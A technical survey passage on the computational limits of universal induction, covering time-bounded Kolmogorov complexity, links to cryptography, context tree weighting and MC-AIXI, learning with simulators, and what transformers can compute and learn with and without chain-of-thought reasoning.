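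A source with an s-bit program can produce data with a depth of about s. For example, its program could contain a long table of answers to colouring problems and print them first. Extrapolating directly from all the data may therefore take time exponential in s, which is no better than Levin search.

Hirahara and Nanashima's solution is to treat most of the past as advice. The universal computer can read advice while it runs, like a file on a disk, but it doesn't have to reproduce it. The predictor works as follows:

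1. It divides the sequence into long blocks.
2. It gives the universal computer all the completed blocks as advice.
3. It uses the part of the current block seen so far as context, which the computer's output must match.
4. It samples the next symbol from the outputs that match.

Under the theorem's assumption, the time stays polynomial for two reasons. First, a fast program of s bits almost always produces data with a depth of at most O(s). Second, the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus O(log t) per block. With enough blocks, the average depth is therefore O(log t), and 2^(O(log t)) is a fixed power of t. In the colouring example, the early blocks may be deep, but later blocks that reuse the table are shallow because the advice already contains it.

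The predictor can't treat the whole past as advice, because each block can add O(log t) bits of excess loss. That would be far too much if every symbol were its own block, but longer blocks spread the loss over more symbols. Suppose the source's program has 4,000 bits, the extra loss is 40 bits per block, and there are 100 blocks of 4,000 symbols. Ignoring constant factors, the excess loss averages 4,000/100 + 40 = 80 bits per block, or 0.02 bits per symbol. By a standard inequality, the predicted probabilities then differ from the true ones by at most about 0.08 on average.

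### The bound and its assumption

The full theorem assumes that a fast randomised algorithm can take any string x of length n and any time limit t and, with probability at least 2/3, output a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). If so, a learner can extrapolate every sequence from an s-bit program that runs in t steps, once the sequence has about

n² · s / (ε⁶ · δ⁵)

blocks, where n is now the number of bits in each block that the learner predicts. This omits constant and logarithmic factors. The predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones except on a fraction δ of occasions, and the running time is polynomial in all these quantities, including t.

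With unlimited time, Solomonoff's method needs only about s/(ε² · δ) blocks. For single-bit blocks and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 blocks per bit of the source's program, compared with 100 billion in the polynomial-time theorem. The method in the simpler proof needs nearly as few blocks as Solomonoff's, but its running time is roughly t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, so it is polynomial only for a fixed δ. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

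The theorem is consistent with the earlier proof that no polynomial-time method can predict every polynomial-time sequence. That proof assumes the source has enough time to run the predictor, but in this theorem the learner may take much longer than the source's t steps.

The more serious limitation is that the assumption is probably false, because an algorithm of this kind would break every pseudorandom generator.

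A weaker assumption is enough if the source isn't too deep. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper assumes only that no one-way function exists, not even one that is secure at infinitely many input lengths but insecure at others. Its learner can then learn, from independent samples, any fast source whose program has a depth of at most O(log n). Even a long program almost always meets this condition if another fast program chose it at random, so deep sources are rare when all sources come from fast random processes. The sources that cryptographers use also come from such processes, and the learner can learn them only because no one-way function exists.

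### What the equivalence means

Efficient general induction and secure cryptography can't both exist. For the weakest goal, heuristic learning, one of the two must exist, unless some functions are secure only at certain input lengths. A proof that a polynomial-time learner works on every efficiently generated source would also prove that a fast program can break every code based on one-way functions. A proof that no such heuristic learner exists would show that a form of one-way function exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP. This is why nobody has proved unconditionally that efficient general induction is impossible, although most complexity theorists believe it is.

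A sceptic could say that the positive theorems are of little use because the learners they describe depend on an assumption that is probably false. Goldberg and colleagues partly agree. They point out that universal extrapolation needs that assumption even for a restricted class of sources that might be easy to learn without it.

The link between compression and learning has produced at least one learner that needs no such assumption. In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova built it from a known fast test that separates the outputs of constant-depth circuits, which may use parity gates, from random data. The learner takes slightly more than polynomial time, provided that the inputs are uniformly random and it can query labels. No other technique is known to learn this class of circuits.

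The equivalence also leaves open how many ordinary sequences a fast method can handle. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time search misses almost all members of some family of sequences that each have a short, fast program. Silva also built a system that searches for such programs and tested it on integer sequences from an online encyclopedia and on cellular automata, which are simple rules that update a row of cells. For 606 of 2,095 distinct sequences, the system found a program that was shorter than the observed data and correctly predicted terms the search hadn't seen. These sequences are a poor sample of the world, since mathematicians tend to record sequences with simple rules, but the results show that a search can fail on almost all of one family and still succeed often on other sequences.

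### Open questions

The survey by Goldberg and colleagues, dated October 14, 2026, lists two central questions about K^t: whether a fast algorithm that estimates K^t on every input would make NP problems easy on average, and whether one that computes it exactly would make P equal to NP. Deciding whether K^t is below a given threshold is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard. Hirahara's 2022 theorem covers only strings with some symbols left unspecified. If the answer to the first question is yes, anyone who could estimate compressibility quickly could not only predict but also solve typical planning and optimisation problems.

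*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the next day, makes progress on the related question of whether a world like Heuristica could exist for the whole polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes built on top of NP. In such a world, all problems in the hierarchy would be easy on typical inputs, but some would be hard in the worst case.

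They show that this depends on how finely an algorithm must distinguish time limits. Suppose x has 1,000 bits. The coarser task is to tell whether x has a program of s bits that runs in, say, 10^12 steps, or has no program of about that length even with 10^24 steps. In the finer task, the second limit is only slightly larger than the first, such as 10^12 + 10^6. In both tasks the programs may toss coins and consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions from the hierarchy. The coarser task is easy if and only if the hierarchy is easy on average, and the finer one is easy if and only if the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. So ruling out this version of Heuristica is equivalent to proving that an efficient algorithm for the coarser task would yield one for the finer task.

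When programs have an oracle for the hierarchy, easy estimation of complexity makes the corresponding problems easy on average, so the answer to the survey's first question is yes in this setting. The question remains open for ordinary K^t, where programs have no oracle. The paper also shows that no proof that treats programs as black boxes can get from the coarser task to the finer one in the worst case, although the gap between them disappears for typical inputs.

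The most direct open question for induction, which Goldberg and colleagues raise, is how weak an assumption about the data would still allow fast extrapolation from every possible beginning. Known methods can take exponential time when the context is deep, and the advice method avoids this at most, but not all, positions in a sequence.

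## Theorems and algorithms that succeed under added assumptions

It is easy to extrapolate quickly from every possible beginning if each symbol depends only on a limited number of the symbols just before it. This is one of several restrictions under which polynomial-time learners provably work, and for some of them the proof needs no unproved assumption. Goldberg and colleagues point out that restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms than universal tasks, for which cryptography rules such algorithms out. The restrictions vary greatly in how much generality a learner has to give up.

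### Averaging over every short memory

A suffix tree is a predictor that reads past bits one at a time, starting with the most recent. The bits it has read determine whether it stops or reads one bit further back. When it stops, they also determine which fixed probability it uses for the next bit. The tree's depth is the furthest back it ever looks. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 677 of depth at most 4, and more than 2^(2^95) of depth at most 96.

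Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes an exact weighted average over all trees up to a chosen depth D. For every context of up to D bits, it counts the 0s and 1s that have followed. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability of another 1 as (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying these estimates together gives KT(s), a probability for all the bits that followed context s. (The letters stand for Krichevsky and Trofimov, who devised the estimate.) The algorithm then works backwards from the longest contexts:

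- P(s) = KT(s) if s has the full length D.
- Otherwise, P(s) = 1/2 · KT(s) + 1/2 · P(0s) · P(1s), where 0s and 1s are the context s with one older bit added in front.

One half corresponds to stopping at s, and the other to looking one bit further back. For the empty context, P is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses the history 1001 with D = 2 as an example. The first two bits only provide context. The next bit, 0, follows the context 10, and the last bit, 1, follows the context 00. Only one bit follows each of these contexts, so each has a P of 1/2. The context 0 is followed by a 0 and then a 1, so its KT is 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8, and its P is 1/2 · 1/8 + 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/16. Nothing has followed the context 1, so its P is 1. For the empty context, P is 1/2 · 1/8 + 1/2 · 3/16 · 1 = 5/32. Listing all five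 trees gives the same answer.

| Tree | Weight | Probability of the two bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 |
| Looks one bit back | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Looks two bits back, but only after a 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |
| Looks two bits back, but only after a 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Always looks two bits back | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |
| Total | 1 | | 10/64 = 5/32 |

At depth D, a new bit changes the counts only for the D + 1 contexts that end just before it. With D = 96, the algorithm therefore updates 97 contexts per bit to average over more than 2^(2^95) trees.

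It also learns quickly. If twenty alternating 0s and 1s follow the opening context, the depth-2 mixture has a total loss of about 6 bits, compared with 20 for guessing, and it gives the next bit in the pattern a probability of about 95%. In general, dominance limits the excess loss to the length of the best tree's description plus the loss from learning the probability at each of its leaves. For a tree with 8 leaves and a million bits of data, the excess loss is at most about 91 bits.

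The restriction excludes some very simple rules. Suppose each bit is the parity of the previous 20 bits, with occasional random errors. A short program can describe this, but a suffix tree needs about a million leaves, one for each 20-bit context, and the learner has to see each context several times.

### MC-AIXI

AIXI predicts and plans, and both parts need an approximation. Veness and colleagues replaced Solomonoff's mixture with context tree weighting, adding the agent's actions to the contexts. They replaced AIXI's search through every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures from the learned model and samples more often from actions that have done well so far. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI, started each task without knowing the rules, and the table shows what it needed to play almost perfectly on a workstation of the time.

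| Task | Main difficulty | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 4 cells | Every observation is the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | Different cells look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | Listening gives the right door 85% of the time | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | The agent must listen while seated, then stand | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
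| 4 × 4 grid | Every observation is the same | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 19,683 possible observations | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent has a slight bias | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | The opponent plays an optimal strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

On these tasks, MC-AIXI matched or beat two other general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Planning several steps ahead mattered most in the extended tiger task. MC-AIXI's average reward there fell from 3.97 to −0.97 with a simpler search that compared only the possible first moves.

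The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent could only see along corridors and smell nearby food. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Its scores were still improving with more experience and more search.

Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound, because the trees would need far too much data. The agent also couldn't plan exploration properly, since the useful results of an experiment often come later than the few steps it could search ahead, so they had it take random actions on a fixed schedule. MC-AIXI was the first practical agent built directly from AIXI's definition, and it showed that the definition can guide a working design. But we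 can learn little about universal induction from its success, because the design leaves out the mixture over all programs.

### Predicting labels when nature is fast

*Learning with Simulators* (June 2026), by Sasha Voitovych, Abhishek Shetty, Noah Golowich and Alexander Rakhlin, allows the inputs to depend on the past in any way that a polynomial-time process can produce. But the learner only has to predict labels, and the labels must follow a fixed rule from a limited class.

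The limit is on the class's VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which assign 1 to everything to the right of some point, have d = 1. In general, a class can label n points in at most about n^d ways. Intervals, for example, have d = 2 and can label 100 points on a line in only 5,051 of about 10^30 possible ways.

A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent inputs, but with arbitrary inputs even thresholds can be impossible to learn. Suppose each input falls in the middle of the interval where the threshold might still be. If the threshold is random, the learner can't predict any label better than by guessing, even though a single threshold fits them all. But a process with a short program can't keep choosing such inputs for long, because doing so for T rounds requires specifying the threshold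 to about T binary places, which takes a program at least about T bits long.

The learner doesn't know which process it faces, so it uses a universal simulator, which samples from a version of the time-bounded universal distribution by running a random program for a limited time. If the true process has a program of s bits, the simulator gives every sequence at least about 2^(−s)/s² times its true probability. The learner then proceeds as follows:

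1. It draws sequences from the simulator and collects N inputs from them.
2. It lists every way that rules in the class can label these inputs, which gives at most about N^d labellings, and trains a standard PAC learner on each one.
3. It starts predicting real labels, each time using one of the resulting rules at random. Every rule loses weight when it is wrong.

One of these rules almost always agrees with the true rule on the simulator's typical inputs. Because the simulator dominates the true process, anything very rare under the simulator is also fairly rare under the true process, so the same rule does well on the real data.

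If the process needs p(T) steps to produce T inputs, the learner's running time is polynomial in T^d and p(T). Its regret is at most about

d · log T + d · s² · 2^s,

ignoring constant factors. The second term doesn't grow with T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. However, for s = 20 that term is already about 400 million times d, and for s = 100 it is about 10^34 times d. Levin search has the same factor of 2^s in its running time, while here it is in the number of errors. An exponential-time version of the learner reduces the second term to d · s.

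The running time also excludes the time taken by a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits given labels. Finding such a rule is NP-hard for some classes, as Pitt and Valiant showed for three-term formulas.

This theorem is compatible with the cryptographic ones because the learner never has to predict an input. It could learn to label the outputs of a secure generator even though it can't extrapolate them. The labels couldn't come from an arbitrary member of a pseudorandom function family, though, because no such family has a fixed VC dimension. If one did, its keys would give only polynomially many labellings of any list of inputs. A tester could collect nearly all the common labellings by trying random keys, then check whether the labels it was given were among them.

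The VC dimension d also appears in the exponent of the running time. With T = 1,000 and d = 10, T^d is 10^30. Voitovych and colleagues prove that exponential dependence on d is unavoidable for learners with access only to simulated sequences and a fitting subroutine, even if the simulator is exact.

### Simulating from the present

A conditional simulator generates possible continuations of the inputs so far, as a weather model does from today's conditions, whereas the universal simulator always starts from the beginning. Access to a conditional simulator makes learning faster and lets the learner handle labels that no rule in the class fits exactly, for example because some are wrong.

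An example shows why simulating continuations from the current point helps with such labels. Suppose a line is divided into a huge number of short stretches, each with a hidden boundary between 0s and 1s. The process picks a stretch at random and shows points that close in on its boundary. No single threshold describes the whole line, but one threshold fits all the points that the learner will see. Complete simulated sequences are nearly useless, because almost all of them come from other stretches. Continuations from the current point show which side the boundary is on, and therefore the label. Voitovych and colleagues prove that without such continuations, some fixed labelling of the line causes regret proportional to T, however many complete sequences the learner draws.

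With a conditional simulator, the learner samples many possible futures at each round and labels the inputs in them by coin toss. It then compares how well the best rule in the class could fit all the data if the current label were 0 and if it were 1, and sets its prediction accordingly. Given a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule, the running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T, with no d in the exponent. The regret is at most about √(d · T · (1 + KL)), where KL is the simulator's expected excess log loss in predicting the inputs and is zero if the simulator is exact. For d = 10 and a million rounds, an exact simulator gives a regret of about 3,000, ignoring constants.

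Running the universal simulator in this way requires conditioning it on the past, which amounts to time-bounded Solomonoff induction. No fast program can do this if one-way functions exist. The difficulty is in finding a program that would have produced the observed past, since picking a program and running it is easy.

Conditioning is feasible for narrower families of processes. In a linear dynamical system, each position is an unknown matrix times the previous position, plus random noise. A simulator can start with a bell-shaped distribution over matrices, update it on the positions so far, draw a matrix and use it to continue the sequence. The regret grows only as √T if the system doesn't grow exponentially and the learner knows the size of the noise. This works even if the system never settles down or the data contain too little information to identify the matrix. Voitovych and colleagues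 prove a similar result for Glauber dynamics, a model from physics in which randomly chosen switches in a network update one at a time under the influence of the others.

Their most general result connects this to compression. If a single simulator can predict every source in a family with excess log loss that grows more slowly than T, then every class of fixed VC dimension is learnable on all those sources, even with imperfect labels. This version of the theorem does not limit the learner's running time.

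### Choosing the inputs

An experimenter can often choose which cases to observe. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs*, by Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, shows how to use that choice to learn constant-depth circuits that have "and", "or" and "not" gates as well as gates that count their inputs modulo a fixed prime. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had found a learner for such circuits without the counting gates in 1993, but nobody had one for the larger class.

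The new learner came from proofs that small circuits of this kind can't compute certain simple functions. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky each gave such a proof in 1987. Their proofs contain a fast test that reads the complete table of a function's values. The test rejects the table of every function that a small circuit in the class can compute, but accepts many random tables. A proof that contains such a test is called natural.

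The learner uses the test on tables that it builds from the unknown function f:

1. It takes a long random string and, for each entry in the table, a different selection of n bits from the string. Any two selections have few positions in common.
2. It asks for the value of f on each selection and writes the answers in the table. Since f has a small circuit, so does the table, and the test rejects it.
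3. Fully random tables often pass, so the learner can use Yao's method to turn the test into a predictor that does slightly better than chance on one of the entries.
4. To predict f on a new input, it puts the input into the positions for that entry. The other selections contain only a few bits of the new input, so the learner can ask for all the values they might need in advance.

A slight advantage in predicting f isn't enough, so the learner applies the method to a harder function that combines many copies of f. This function is chosen so that even a slight advantage in predicting it leads to accurate predictions of f.

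The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning about 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. The test recognises a circuit as small only if the table is long enough, and for polynomial-size circuits the table needs about that many entries. With c = 2 and n = 1,000, the running time is about 10^30 steps, far below 2^1,000 but still impractical.

*Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, by the same four researchers, extends the method to labels that no circuit in the class fits exactly. This requires a test that also rejects truth tables close to those of small circuits. The learner still has to make queries, and the inputs must still be uniformly random.

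The technique can't work for circuits that compute pseudorandom functions, because the test would distinguish those functions from random ones. That probably rules out shallow circuits of majority gates. According to *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020), Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam extended the result to show, roughly, that a typical class of circuits either contains pseudorandom functions or has a learner much faster than exhaustive search.

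### Networks that run any learning algorithm

A polynomial-size neural network can compute anything that a polynomial-time program can, so using one doesn't seem to restrict the target function. The uncertain part is whether training finds the right weights. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that if some polynomial-time algorithm learns a family of functions from random examples, then gradient descent on a suitable polynomial-size network reaches almost the same accuracy. The training uses one example at a time, and the starting weights don't depend on which function in the family is the target.

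Abbe and Sandon's network is a computer that uses gradient descent to write to its memory. Each unit's output is constant when its input is above 1.5 or below −1.5. In those ranges, a small change in a weight doesn't affect the output, so gradient descent doesn't change the weight. Abbe and Sandon use such units to build the learning algorithm as a circuit that training never alters. Other weights store one bit each, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The circuit controls which of these weights gradient descent can change, and the learning rate is just large enough for one update to reverse a weight's sign.

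Gradient descent changes nothing when the network's output is right, so the network can store a label only when its output is wrong. During the learning phase, the circuit takes a random bit as a guess at the label and outputs the opposite. If the guess was right, the output is wrong, and the update writes the example and its label to memory. Otherwise the memory doesn't change, so the network needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

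For parity rules over 500 positions, the memory holds about 250,000 bits. After about 1,000 examples, it contains enough equations for the circuit to work out the label of any new input. No statistical-query learner can learn parity rules efficiently. Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent fails on parity rules if each step averages over all possible inputs, even when the noise is exponentially small.

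Gradient descent can imitate any learner if its batches are small enough for the precision of its arithmetic. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that a batch size below 1/(8ρ) is sufficient, where ρ is the rounding error. With ρ = 2^(−10), this allows batches of up to 127 examples. An average of b yes-or-no answers is a multiple of 1/b, so a precise enough average reveals the exact count, from which a learner can recover single examples. When the batch size is well above (log n)/ρ², where n is the number of inputs, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner. For 1,000 inputs and the same ρ, that threshold is about 10 million examples. The power of gradient descent at batch sizes between these two limits is unknown.

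Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses their activation function in practice, and their learning rate, about 2 × 10^83 in the version that tolerates noise, is so high that training keeps overshooting the minimum. They sketch how a more ordinary network might work, but say that running the original algorithm directly would be much more efficient.

The starting weights have to contain a learning algorithm, so whoever designs the network must already have one. Abbe and Sandon point out that it could be a general algorithm that learns anything learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on time and examples. The obvious one tries every short program, with a running time like that of Levin search. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training, from random starting weights, learns everything that is efficiently learnable. But it does mean that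 any proof that deep learning can't learn some efficiently learnable task needs a further assumption about the starting weights, the batch size or the precision.

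## Theorems about transformers, with and without written reasoning

Abbe and Sandon designed their network to suit a proof, but other theorems cover the transformers that language models use. A transformer reads text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network processes the result. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. Theorists have found fairly exact limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, and on how much more it can compute if it first writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. They know less about which of these computations transformers can learn through training.

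### What one pass can compute

A transformer processes all positions in a layer at once, which makes it fast to train on parallel hardware. But the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a computation can have, however long the input is.

The class TC⁰ captures this restriction. It contains the yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a fixed depth. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1, and depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, TC⁰ contains parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. One layer of gates can compare that number with every possible value at once, and two more layers can use the results to decide whether it is odd.

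In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single pass stays within TC⁰ if the transformer's numbers have at most about log n bits for an input of n tokens. This holds because each layer does only arithmetic that shallow threshold circuits can do, and the number of layers is fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any practical model uses.

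Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the usual proof adds a long list of numbers exactly and rounds only at the end, whereas computers round after every addition. They prove the same limit with realistic rounding for fixed-point numbers but leave the floating-point case open. They also show that if the number of bits per number doesn't grow with the input, one pass can't even compute parity on long inputs.

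One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is deciding whether a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges a row of five cups, puts every cup back where it started. Following the instructions one at a time takes n stages. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one, so a circuit can also combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions, but the number of rounds still grows with n.

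David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. If a fixed-depth threshold circuit could solve the cups problem, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt. P probably contains problems that are even harder for a transformer. If one pass could always determine whether a set of if-then rules leads from given facts to a given conclusion, TC⁰ would equal P.

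### Simulating a Turing machine in writing

After a transformer writes a token, it reads that token on the next pass, so each written token extends the calculation by another pass through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

With n input tokens and t written ones, the model makes n + t passes, and each pass attends to at most n + t positions. They can't solve more because an ordinary computer can simulate all of this with about (n + t)² short arithmetic operations.

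The other direction requires a transformer that imitates any polynomial-time Turing machine. Such a machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table of rules, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The transformer can't store the tape, so at each step it writes one token that records only what changed.

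| Step | Head is on | New state | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | B | X | Right |
| 2 | Cell 2 | B | Y | Right |
| 3 | Cell 3 | C | Z | Left |
| 4 | Cell 2 | C | Y | Left |
| 5 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

To produce the fifth token, the transformer takes the current state, C, from the fourth. It adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which means the head is back on cell 1. Attention then finds the latest step at which the head was on that cell, step 1, and retrieves the X. The small network at the end of the layer works as the table of rules and produces the next token from C and X.

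Attention computes averages instead of sums, so at position i it gives the tape head's location divided by i, and the number for the same cell changes from step to step. Merrill and Sabharwal cancel the i by pairing this number with 1/i and rescaling the pair to length 1. The proof needs a slightly more flexible version of the rescaling operation that transformers already contain, as well as idealised attention that ignores everything except the best matches.

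The number of written steps matters a great deal.

| Written steps for n input tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, about log n bits |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

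A short chain adds little because few short chains are possible. Ten written bits can form only 1,024 texts, so a circuit about a thousand times larger can check all of them in parallel without becoming much deeper. For chains of intermediate length, the theory is still imprecise. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates the known bounds: a transformer with r written steps can do anything a Turing machine does in r steps, but nothing that takes a Turing machine more than roughly r² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

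Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which each written token is the output of one gate in a circuit, so T steps can evaluate any circuit with T gates. The transformer stores the circuit's layout in the numbers that mark each position, and each input length can have a different transformer. The resulting class, P/poly, is larger than P and even contains some uncomputable problems, because no program has to be able to generate the whole series of circuits.

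Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cups problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Shallow transformers that wrote down the arrangement after each instruction solved it. To test whether the written steps had helped by providing more information during training, they trained a third group to output the same intermediate arrangements immediately, without being able to read them back. That group also failed.

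### Learning parity with the working shown

A transformer may be unable to learn a function that it can represent, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions don't show that training would find them. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, TC⁰ contains functions that no fast learner can learn, including Kearns and Valiant's decryption rules. A transformer can compute any parity rule in one pass, but a learner given only averages over the data gets almost no information about which positions are in the hidden set.

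*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies what changes if the training data include intermediate results. Suppose the hidden set contains positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 of an 8-bit input. For the input 01001001, an ordinary training example gives only the final label, 1. An example with intermediate results gives the parity of bits 2 and 3, which is 1, then the parity of bits 5 and 8, which is 0, and then the parity of those two results, which is the final label.

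Each label now depends on just two earlier bits. With 64 input bits, there are 2,016 possible pairs to compare, rather than about 1.8 × 10^18 sets of 32 positions. The right pair is also easy to recognise because, over 10,000 examples, its parity matches the label every time, while a wrong pair's parity matches about 5,000 times, give or take 100.

Wies and colleagues prove that gradient descent then learns the rule with a polynomial number of examples and updates. Their proof is for a recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. During training, the network is given the correct earlier results, but afterwards it uses its own. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so 31 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each give at most a 3.1% chance.

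Without the intermediate labels, the number of updates grows exponentially if each update uses the average gradient over all the data. Abbe and Sandon showed that training on one example at a time can avoid this limit. Wies and colleagues found a similar gap with a standard transformer, which easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate labels but learned nothing without them in more than two million steps.

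Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity rule in a single update, given slightly more than d² examples of d bits each. Their design makes this easier because a fixed part of the network already computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which two positions to combine at each step.

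Another model must use its own intermediate results during training, so early mistakes spoil the steps that follow. With a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones work, this model can learn a rule with k positions in about log2(k) updates, or five for k = 32. Training still compares every step with the correct intermediate label. In experiments with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples, the model trained only on final answers made no progress, and the one that used its own results without a filter became unstable. The other two models learned the rule.

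Wies and colleagues extend their theorem from parity to every function in P. Any such function has a polynomial-size circuit, and the training data can include the output of each gate. This is consistent with the cryptographic theorems, because whoever supplies those outputs must already be able to compute the function step by step. An eavesdropper without the key can label encrypted messages with the originals but can't write out the steps of decryption.

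### Sparse parities

A network can sometimes find the relevant positions in a parity rule from final labels alone if there are only a few of them. With k relevant bits out of n, there are roughly n^k possible sets of positions, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k. Statistical-query bounds imply that the number of steps gradient descent needs with a constant level of noise grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

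Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit. They used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 relevant positions, and 15 network configurations, from single units to two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the random starting weights, and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

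The networks had no built-in preference for rules that use few positions, but their training times still grew in line with the number of position sets of the same size as the rule's, rather than the number of sets of any size. With 30 positions, there are 27,405 sets of 4 and about a billion sets in total. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for most of the run and then rose suddenly.

Barak and colleagues attribute that pattern to the gradient, which they say is slightly larger for the relevant positions from the start. In their account, which they prove for some simplified cases, training gradually amplifies this difference long before it affects accuracy. If training were instead a random search that eventually gets lucky, some runs would have succeeded very early, but none of a million did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples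 the network saw.

"Near the limit" here means near the limit for algorithms that work with averages. Without noise, Gaussian elimination, which doesn't rely on averages, solves the 30-bit problem from a few dozen examples in a fraction of a second. The growth rate worsened on larger inputs, so the experiments don't show that training stays near the limit as n increases.

### A general theory of learning from chains

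*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the intermediate steps help in general. In its model, one fixed rule chooses the next token from the text so far. The learner applies this rule T times, and the last token is the answer. The training data include either the whole chain or only the answer.

When the learner sees whole chains, the problem reduces to ordinary learning, because a chain of T tokens gives T examples of the rule choosing a token. Learning from chains is fast if the class of rules has a moderate VC dimension and a fast algorithm can find a next-token rule that fits such examples. A learner that sees only answers may need a number of examples proportional to T, compared with log T for whole chains.

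The difference in computing time is larger. Suppose the rule is a half-space applied to the last d bits. With chains, linear programming finds the rule in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues prove that without chains, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can always succeed, provided shallow threshold circuits are hard to learn. They do this by showing that a half-space applied repeatedly to its own output can imitate any such circuit.

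They also construct a class of next-token rules that covers every program up to a chosen length that runs in T steps. As before, each token records one step of a Turing machine. A machine with 100 states and three tape symbols has 300 rules, and each step in a chain shows the result of one rule, so the learner can fill in the table of rules from the chains. By the standard sample bound, about 38,000 examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, whether the program runs for a thousand steps or a million.

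This is close to the guarantee of Solomonoff induction. The amount of data needed depends on the program's length and hardly at all on how long it runs, and the learner takes polynomial time. Without the chains, the same number of examples would be enough, but the learner would have to search for the program. The polynomial running time therefore depends on having the chains, which natural data doesn't usually include. For example, a weather record doesn't include the steps of the process that produced the weather.

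Joshi and colleagues judge a learner only by its final answers. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting an output as wrong if any token in the chain is wrong.

### Rewarding only the final answer

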